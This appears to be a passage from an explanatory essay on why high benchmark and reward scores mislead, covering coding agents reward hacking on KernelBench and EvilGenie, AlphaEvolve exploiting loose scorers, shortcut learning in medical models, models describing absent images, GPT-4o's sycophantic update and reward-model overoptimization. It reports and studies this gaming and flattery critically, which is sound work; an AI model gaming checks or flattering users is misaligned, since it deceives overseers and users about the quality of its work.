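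The benchmark was still unsafe to use without looking at the kernels. The lab reported that models sometimes called a ready-made library instead of writing a kernel, or wrote a kernel and never used it. After the lab blocked the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. It advised researchers to inspect any high-scoring output, even after all the automatic checks.

Some later systems limit what the model can change. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that may edit only the kernel, not the timing code, data or reference programs. This prevents an agent from rewriting its own test, but the test can still be faulty. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on a similar system, cites a new benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, that compares kernels with hardware limits.

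Language models have also become better at writing GPU kernels. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports that a model trained for this wrote correct kernels for 98.8 per cent of KernelBench tasks and faster ones for 96.8 per cent. On tasks that combine several operations, its kernels were 2.8 times faster than code from PyTorch's automatic optimiser. These are still KernelBench scores, but a speedup of 2.8 is much easier to believe than one of 150, because a GPU that combines operations doesn't have to move the same data repeatedly.

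### Gains that disappear on held-out tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tried to measure how often a higher score means a better program. Reward hacking is the usual machine-learning term for raising a score through an exploit. The researchers let agents improve code over many steps, using three leading models in five configurations. The agents saw their scores on a public set of tasks. The researchers kept back a second set, meant to represent real use, and checked whether the code had improved there too.

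On KernelBench, 73.8 per cent of the optimisations raised the visible score without improving performance on the held-out tasks. On ALE-Bench, which tests the design of algorithms, the figure was 46.8 per cent. The rate rose as the agents continued, from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. This fits selection pressure, since the easiest real improvements probably come early and an agent that keeps going has more chances to find changes that only help on the visible tasks.

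The researchers also had agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. This cut the rate on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently lower the rate on ALE-Bench, and in some settings the rate went up.

These rates do not show that agents cheated three times out of four. A kernel legitimately optimized for one input size but slow on another would count as reward hacking in this study. Noisy timings on the held-out tasks could also hide a small real gain.

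In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) show that held-out tests can mislead. They gave coding agents programming contest problems with test files the agents could read and edit, and kept some tests hidden. On 145 clearly stated problems, six solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged two of the six to be honest attempts. Three other solutions used rules of thumb that did not solve the problem in general but passed every test, including the hidden ones. A language model that read the code detected clear cases of reward hacking much more reliably than the hidden tests did.

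The workshop study's main finding is still strong evidence against trusting the visible score, because a user with other tasks gets no benefit whether the agent cheated or fitted its code too closely to the visible tasks. The distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. More varied tasks can expose overfitted code, but a fault in the timing or checking code has to be fixed separately.

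### Loose and exact checks in mathematics

Some mathematical problems allow a far stricter check than timing a program. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to evolve programs, much as Sakana's system did, and selects among them using a scoring program written by the user. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

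The first problem they attempted went badly. They wanted a function *f* that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was

min ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

where the minimum is over all shifts *t* from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that this can never exceed 0.411. But AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program only estimated the integrals. Every time, it eventually found highly irregular functions that exploited the errors in the estimates and got impossibly high scores. The proven bound served the same purpose as the speed of a GPU's memory, since a score above it had to be wrong.

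Such an error can arise when the scoring program estimates the area under a function by sampling its height at points a distance *h* apart and multiplying each height by *h*. A spike of height 1 and width *h*/100 has an area of *h*/100, but if it sits exactly on one of these points, the program counts its area as *h*, a hundred times too much. If the spike falls between two points, the program misses it. A program that checks whether a function is positive by testing it only at whole numbers has the same weakness. It would pass the function (*x* − ½)² − 0.01, which is negative at ½.

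Georgiev and colleagues found a better method for similar problems. They allowed only step functions made of flat pieces of equal width, so a spike can be no narrower than one piece. The overlap of such a function with a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of pieces, so its minimum occurs at one of those shifts. A computer can therefore find the minimum from a finite list of sums, without estimating it. They did not return to their first problem, but this method improved the known bounds on several others like it.

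Other problems need an extra step to make an approximate answer exact. One example is finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. A scoring program that tolerates small overlaps would reward an arrangement with one sphere too many. In a post copied on Neon Vagabond's *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'", including this kind of lenient scoring. The team reduced the total overlap to below about 10⁻²⁰, then showed mathematically that an arrangement with no overlap must exist. This raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

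No finite set of scores can establish that a formula holds for infinitely many cases. In one problem about finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for every prime number tested. A second AI system derived a proof that it would always work, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This was possible only because the proof was fairly simple. For the four-dimensional version, the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* likewise requires that, for AI discoveries in mathematics, either a computer confirm a proof or an expert certify the result.

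Even an exact check can test the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes moved toward trivial solutions they did not want, and they had to design the scoring to avoid these. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) therefore still leaves mathematicians to make sure that the score reflects the mathematics they intend.

Exact checking also protects good results from unfair suspicion. Another problem was to find a function that, when combined with itself, came as close as possible to a flat-topped block, which would score 1. The record was 0.889. AlphaEvolve first reached 0.896, two other researchers then reached 0.902 by a different method, and a longer run of AlphaEvolve reached 0.961. The winning function had 50,000 steps and was so irregular that the team had trouble plotting it. It looked much like the functions that had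 received undeserved scores on the first problem, and its score had risen suddenly. But it was a step function, so anyone with the list of heights can recompute the score without estimating an integral, and 0.961 is below the proven limit of 1.

Engineers have found uses for strange-looking results too. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. This is the company's own account and gives no measurements, but Google had good reason to check the circuit carefully before manufacturing it.

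## Medical predictions judged by accuracy

Researchers usually judge a medical prediction model by its accuracy on patients it wasn't trained on. They collect records, set aside a random part as a test set, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions for the test patients with what happened. A high score can mislead even if nobody cheats and the software works correctly. The model may accurately predict something other than what doctors need to know, or it may predict the right thing from clues that will be missing when doctors use it.

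### Health-care cost as a measure of need

Many American health systems offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The study used a large academic hospital's records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked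 doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

Outsiders can rarely study commercial software closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' medical records, so they could check whether people with equal scores were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood-pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

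The cause was the *label*, the quantity a developer trains a model to predict. The software's developer had chosen a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which the software predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

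Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and lower trust in doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive. Less of the money spent on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

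### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

Suppose treating each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, because the Black patient receives less care. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $12,000, so a perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs of at least $15,000, a white patient qualifies with five conditions but a Black patient needs seven, because six cost only $14,400.

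If *R* is the predicted cost and *k* the yearly spending per condition in a patient's group, the patient has *R*/*k* conditions. At equal scores, Black patients therefore have more conditions than white patients by a factor of

*k*(white) / *k*(Black) = 3,000 / 2,400 = 1.25

The real factor at the 97th percentile was 4.8/3.8, or about 1.26.

Predicting cost more accurately would not remove this bias, because the model would reproduce the difference in spending more exactly. Leaving race out of the data does not remove it either, since last year's bills already reflect the lower spending on Black patients. Cost understated the needs of Black patients by more than those of other patients, which moved Black patients down the ranking. If it had understated everyone's need by the same amount, the score would still have ranked patients correctly.

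An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the problem. Cost and need are strongly correlated because sicker people generally cost more to treat, and Black patients made up only about 12 per cent of the records.

### Choosing another label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, each to predict a different label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in records not used for training.

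| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, so a developer could not choose a label by accuracy alone. But the model that predicted chronic conditions put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model that predicted total cost.

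The study's best-known figure is higher and comes from simulating an unbiased score. The researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among the automatic candidates from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the simulation could only replace white patients with Black ones, so it never added sick white patients whom the software had also missed. It also used the patients' actual health, which no model can know in advance, so 26.7 per cent is probably a better guide to the share that a different label could produce in practice.

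Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but their judgement did little to correct the bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The maker had reasons to use cost. Insurance claims record it precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not reduce total spending and mainly help by preventing emergencies. An insurer could have correctly used the same scores to forecast its bills.

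The researchers contacted the software's maker only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company tried a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the software.

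The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses may go unrecorded, and the real gap could be larger than one condition. Researchers running drug trials take a similar risk when they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead of counting strokes.

### Pneumonia in X-rays from different hospitals

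A model can also predict a suitable label from the wrong evidence. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They based their networks on CheXNet, whose developers had claimed that it matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia.

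Their main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | New patients from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
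| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks did worse on X-rays from elsewhere in all five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, too few for a precise result.

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the combined set. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays had the pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent at NIH, so a network could do well on the combined set by rating any X-ray from Mount Sinai as more likely to show pneumonia.

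Consider a rule that looks only at the hospital. It ranks a pair correctly if the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and wrongly if they come the other way round. If both come from the same hospital, it has to guess. Let *p* be Mount Sinai's share of the X-rays with pneumonia and *q* its share of those without. Then

AUC = (1 + *p* − *q*) / 2

Across both full collections, *p* is 0.915 and *q* is 0.201, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test X-rays and got 0.861, higher than any of the networks trained and tested at a single hospital. Like Kali, the program that could only delete code, the rule was a trivial baseline that made an impressive score look ordinary. The team added it only after outside reviewers commented on the analysis.

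The networks could easily have learned this rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to name the hospital, it was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 regions in a typical image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in equipment or image compression may have left traces across the whole image.

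To test whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue, the researchers assembled new training collections. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. With a rate of 5 per cent at both, a network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same collection and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, a network scored 0.899 on the collection and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better clue raised the first score by 0.16 but did not raise the Indiana score. The second network may also have learned less about lungs, but the Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.09 either way, so the fall there could be chance.

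The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, 0.815, although that figure is imprecise too. So combining the hospitals was not necessarily a mistake, but it would be wrong to expect 0.931 at a new hospital.

### Why a random test set misses shortcuts

The model relied on the hospital as a shortcut, which machine-learning researchers call *shortcut learning*. Evolved networks had done much the same when they followed the alternation of food and poison and ignored the objects in front of them.

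A random test set is good at detecting a different fault, memorisation, because a network that has memorised individual X-rays will do badly on new ones. Zech and colleagues also made sure that no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets, so a network could not succeed by recognising a patient. But a random split leaves the relationship between hospital and disease unchanged. If a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays show pneumonia in the training set, about a third will in the test set too. The shortcut therefore works equally well in both, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading score.

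At a new hospital, every X-ray comes from the same place, so the shortcut can't help rank them. Testing each hospital's X-rays separately removes the shortcut for the same reason and needs no new data, but it works only if the researcher knows which groups to separate. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Among patients X-rayed with portable machines, 41.1 per cent of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8 per cent of those in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in reversed colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

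Some shortcuts also work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube appears in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network that looks for tubes could do well wherever doctors use this treatment. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated yet and have no tube. Testing at other hospitals would not expose this problem. It also would not have exposed the bias in the cost scores, which the maker found across its national records.

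The pneumonia labels were also inconsistent across hospitals. Zech and colleagues used software to label the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. NIH and Indiana used stricter rules. Part of the difference between pneumonia rates of 34.2 and 1.2 per cent may therefore come from the labelling rather than from how many patients were ill. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully separate such causes.

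### Medical questions answered without the image

Companies report how newer models that accept both images and text score on medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images and asked the questions again. They used 743 multiple-choice questions from a collection named after the medical journal *NEJM* and 1,141 from one named after *JAMA*. Many of these questions include a case history that may give the answer away, so they also picked out 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the image and then without it.

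| Model | *NEJM* | *JAMA* | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The models may have done nothing wrong in producing the *JAMA* result. Clinicians who reviewed the collection judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text, and a good doctor would also use the case history. But it would be a mistake to read 86.6 per cent as a measure of how well GPT-5 interprets medical images.

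The 175 questions are harder to explain away. Guessing among five options would give 20 per cent, and three of the four models in the table got more than 37 per cent. GPT-5 kept 57 per cent of its original score, but part of that is luck. With the 20 points for guessing taken off both scores, it kept

(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) ≈ 38 per cent

of its advantage over chance.

Gu and colleagues found one source of this advantage by replacing the four incorrect options in each question with answers from unrelated questions. GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7 to 20 per cent, the level of chance. Its earlier success had therefore depended on the original set of options, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct among similar options. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9 per cent, since the unrelated options were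 easy to rule out.

In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. They take this as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. But the drop is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have given the same answers as before, so the 83.3 per cent that had been right would now be wrong, and it would have scored at most 16.7 per cent.

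### Descriptions of images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when they received no images. These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80 per cent with images would keep 62.5 per cent of that accuracy by guessing at random.

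The models often described images that nobody had given them and expressed no doubt, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. On 200 questions about missing images, the models they tested did this more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did it 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

They also trained a small language model that could not process images. It learned from the text of ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. Its base model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It had learned patterns in the wording and options. The held-out questions shared those patterns so, as with Zech's random split, testing on them could not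 reveal the shortcut.

To find questions that models can answer from text alone, benchmark developers sometimes tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues simply left the image out, so the usual check may miss some of these questions. The researchers suspect that models use more hidden patterns when they behave as if an image were present, but say they have not identified the mechanism.

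One remedy is to remove every question that any of three models answers correctly without the image. In MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, this left only 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

The lower figure is not a fair estimate of its ability to read such images. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options, so 15.4 per cent is worse than guessing. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

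1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

of the questions. The filter keeps any question whose wording leads all three models to the wrong answer, so the remaining questions are unusually misleading. Asadi and colleagues likewise warn against treating the new scores as absolute. They recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and the order of those models changed on two of the three benchmarks they cleaned.

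### What removing the image can establish

A correct answer given without the image shows that the question can be answered without it, but not how the model answers when it has the image. A radiologist who could guess a diagnosis from the case history would still look at the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better even on the study's stricter tests, and they regard this as a real but modest improvement.

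When a model is given an image, its answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares the model's answers with and without the image, then looks for signs of a mirage in the model's internal activity. The paper treats the comparison as a proxy, since a model could examine an image carefully and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

Training gives a model surprisingly little reason to use images if the text is informative enough. *Loss* is the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers that training tries to reduce. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives the extra loss of the best model that ignores images, compared with the best model that uses them:

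*L*(text only) − *L*(text and image) = β

where β is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. If the wording gives no hint, the image can reduce the average loss by up to 0.69, in the usual units. If the wording already makes one answer 95 per cent likely, the most it can save is 0.20. A model built on a strong language model starts close to the best text-only solution, so it has little left to gain from learning to see.

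Across ten subject areas in the same paper, the accuracy gain from adding the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A good score in one area is therefore weak evidence that a model uses images in another.

A model that reads real images well could still do harm in a clinic if an upload failed unnoticed and the model invented the missing image. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, its answers leaned towards disease and often included heart attacks and skin cancer. The safe response is to say that the image is missing. GPT-4o often refused to answer the 175 questions without their images, so it got only 3.4 per cent of them right, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

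## AI answers judged by human approval

A request for advice on leaving a job has no answer key, unlike an exam question about an X-ray. To learn which answers to such requests are good, AI developers show people two answers and ask which they prefer. People can't compare every answer a model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons people do make to train a reward model, which scores the remaining answers.

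### How ratings become a training target

A reward model is usually a language model altered to give each answer a number instead of writing text. If two answers score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 points means a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

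Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model stays unchanged. It writes *n* answers to a request, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The score can differ from the intended outcome if the reward model mispredicts people's choices or if people prefer an answer that does not help them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still have given the hand a high score, because the people watching approved of it.

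### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

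An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which is true when *w* is more than a third. A small increase in *w* near that point reverses which answer the training rewards, even though both signals still score the answers as before.

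Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

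The update had good figures, but a few testers had misgivings. The company released it because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a trial that counts approval. Similarly, the pneumonia networks had passed a random test set because the hospital was as good a clue in the test set as in training. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the trial's figures, but those impressions did not come from the thumbs ratings.

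By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer, but a person who leaves a job on a chatbot's encouragement may not find out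 for months whether the advice was good.

The two posts are OpenAI's own account, and they include no measurements of how sycophantic the model became. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because it made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

A reward model with no taste for flattery would still overrate the answers it scores highest. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus noise, that the noise is independent of quality and averages zero, and that both follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions. If μ is the average quality, an answer that scores *m* has an expected quality of

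μ + (*m* − μ) × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from the score. It is below 1 if there is any noise, so a high scorer's expected quality is closer to the average than its score is.

For example, let the average quality be 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for quality and 5 for noise. The fraction is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. An answer that scores 80 is 30 points above average, but we should expect its quality to be only 24 points above average, or 74. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10, the fraction would be 0.5 and the expected quality would be 65.

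Noise here includes any undeserved points that a reward model gives an answer every time, which averaging cannot remove.

Choosing by a noisy score is still worthwhile. With the first set of numbers, the best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 28 points above average, and its quality will be about 22 points above average. Choosing by true quality would give an answer about 25 points above average. The noise lowers the chosen answer's quality by about 3 points, but the winning score overstates that quality by nearly 6. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

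Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so stronger selection never makes the answers worse, although their quality rises less than the score does. When Gao and colleagues measured this in practice, the answers did get worse.

### The curve found by Gao and colleagues

Measuring the effect with people would have required a huge number of judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they selected answers by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

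They expressed the strength of selection as a *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and selection changes this to *p*(*x*), then

KL = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

where the sum is over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. If selection changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero. Suppose a model gives a blunt answer half the time and a flattering one half the time, and selection leaves only the flattering one. That answer has become twice as likely, so the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

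For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on *n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

It grows slowly, from 1.4 at *n* = 10 to 5.9 at *n* = 1,000 and 10 at *n* = 60,000.

As *n* increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the average gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

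The constant *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance, *d* = *a*/*b*, the gain is back to zero. The table uses invented constants, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, which put the peak at *d* = 2.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
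|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, a developer who chose from 60,000 answers would do no better than one who chose from four or five.

The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it fitted the new results well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

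One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". From 100 answers, it picked one that described a tornado as a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for single questions do not follow the curve exactly, though, and the gold score for this one later recovered.

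The shrinkage formula cannot explain a fall in quality, so some of the proxy's errors must break the formula's assumptions. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the proxy would learn to reward length. This would do little harm among ordinary answers, but when a developer selects hard for the score, the answers would keep getting longer after the extra length stopped being useful.

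The gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger or had more training data, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

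No human raters took part in measuring these curves, and the gold model was an imperfect judge. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked one that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than it had scored "A sponge". The experiment measured how far a proxy's scores diverge from those of the model that trained it, so it could not detect errors that the two models shared.

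### Later tests of the curve

Later researchers have found the same kind of curve with methods that adjust a language model directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

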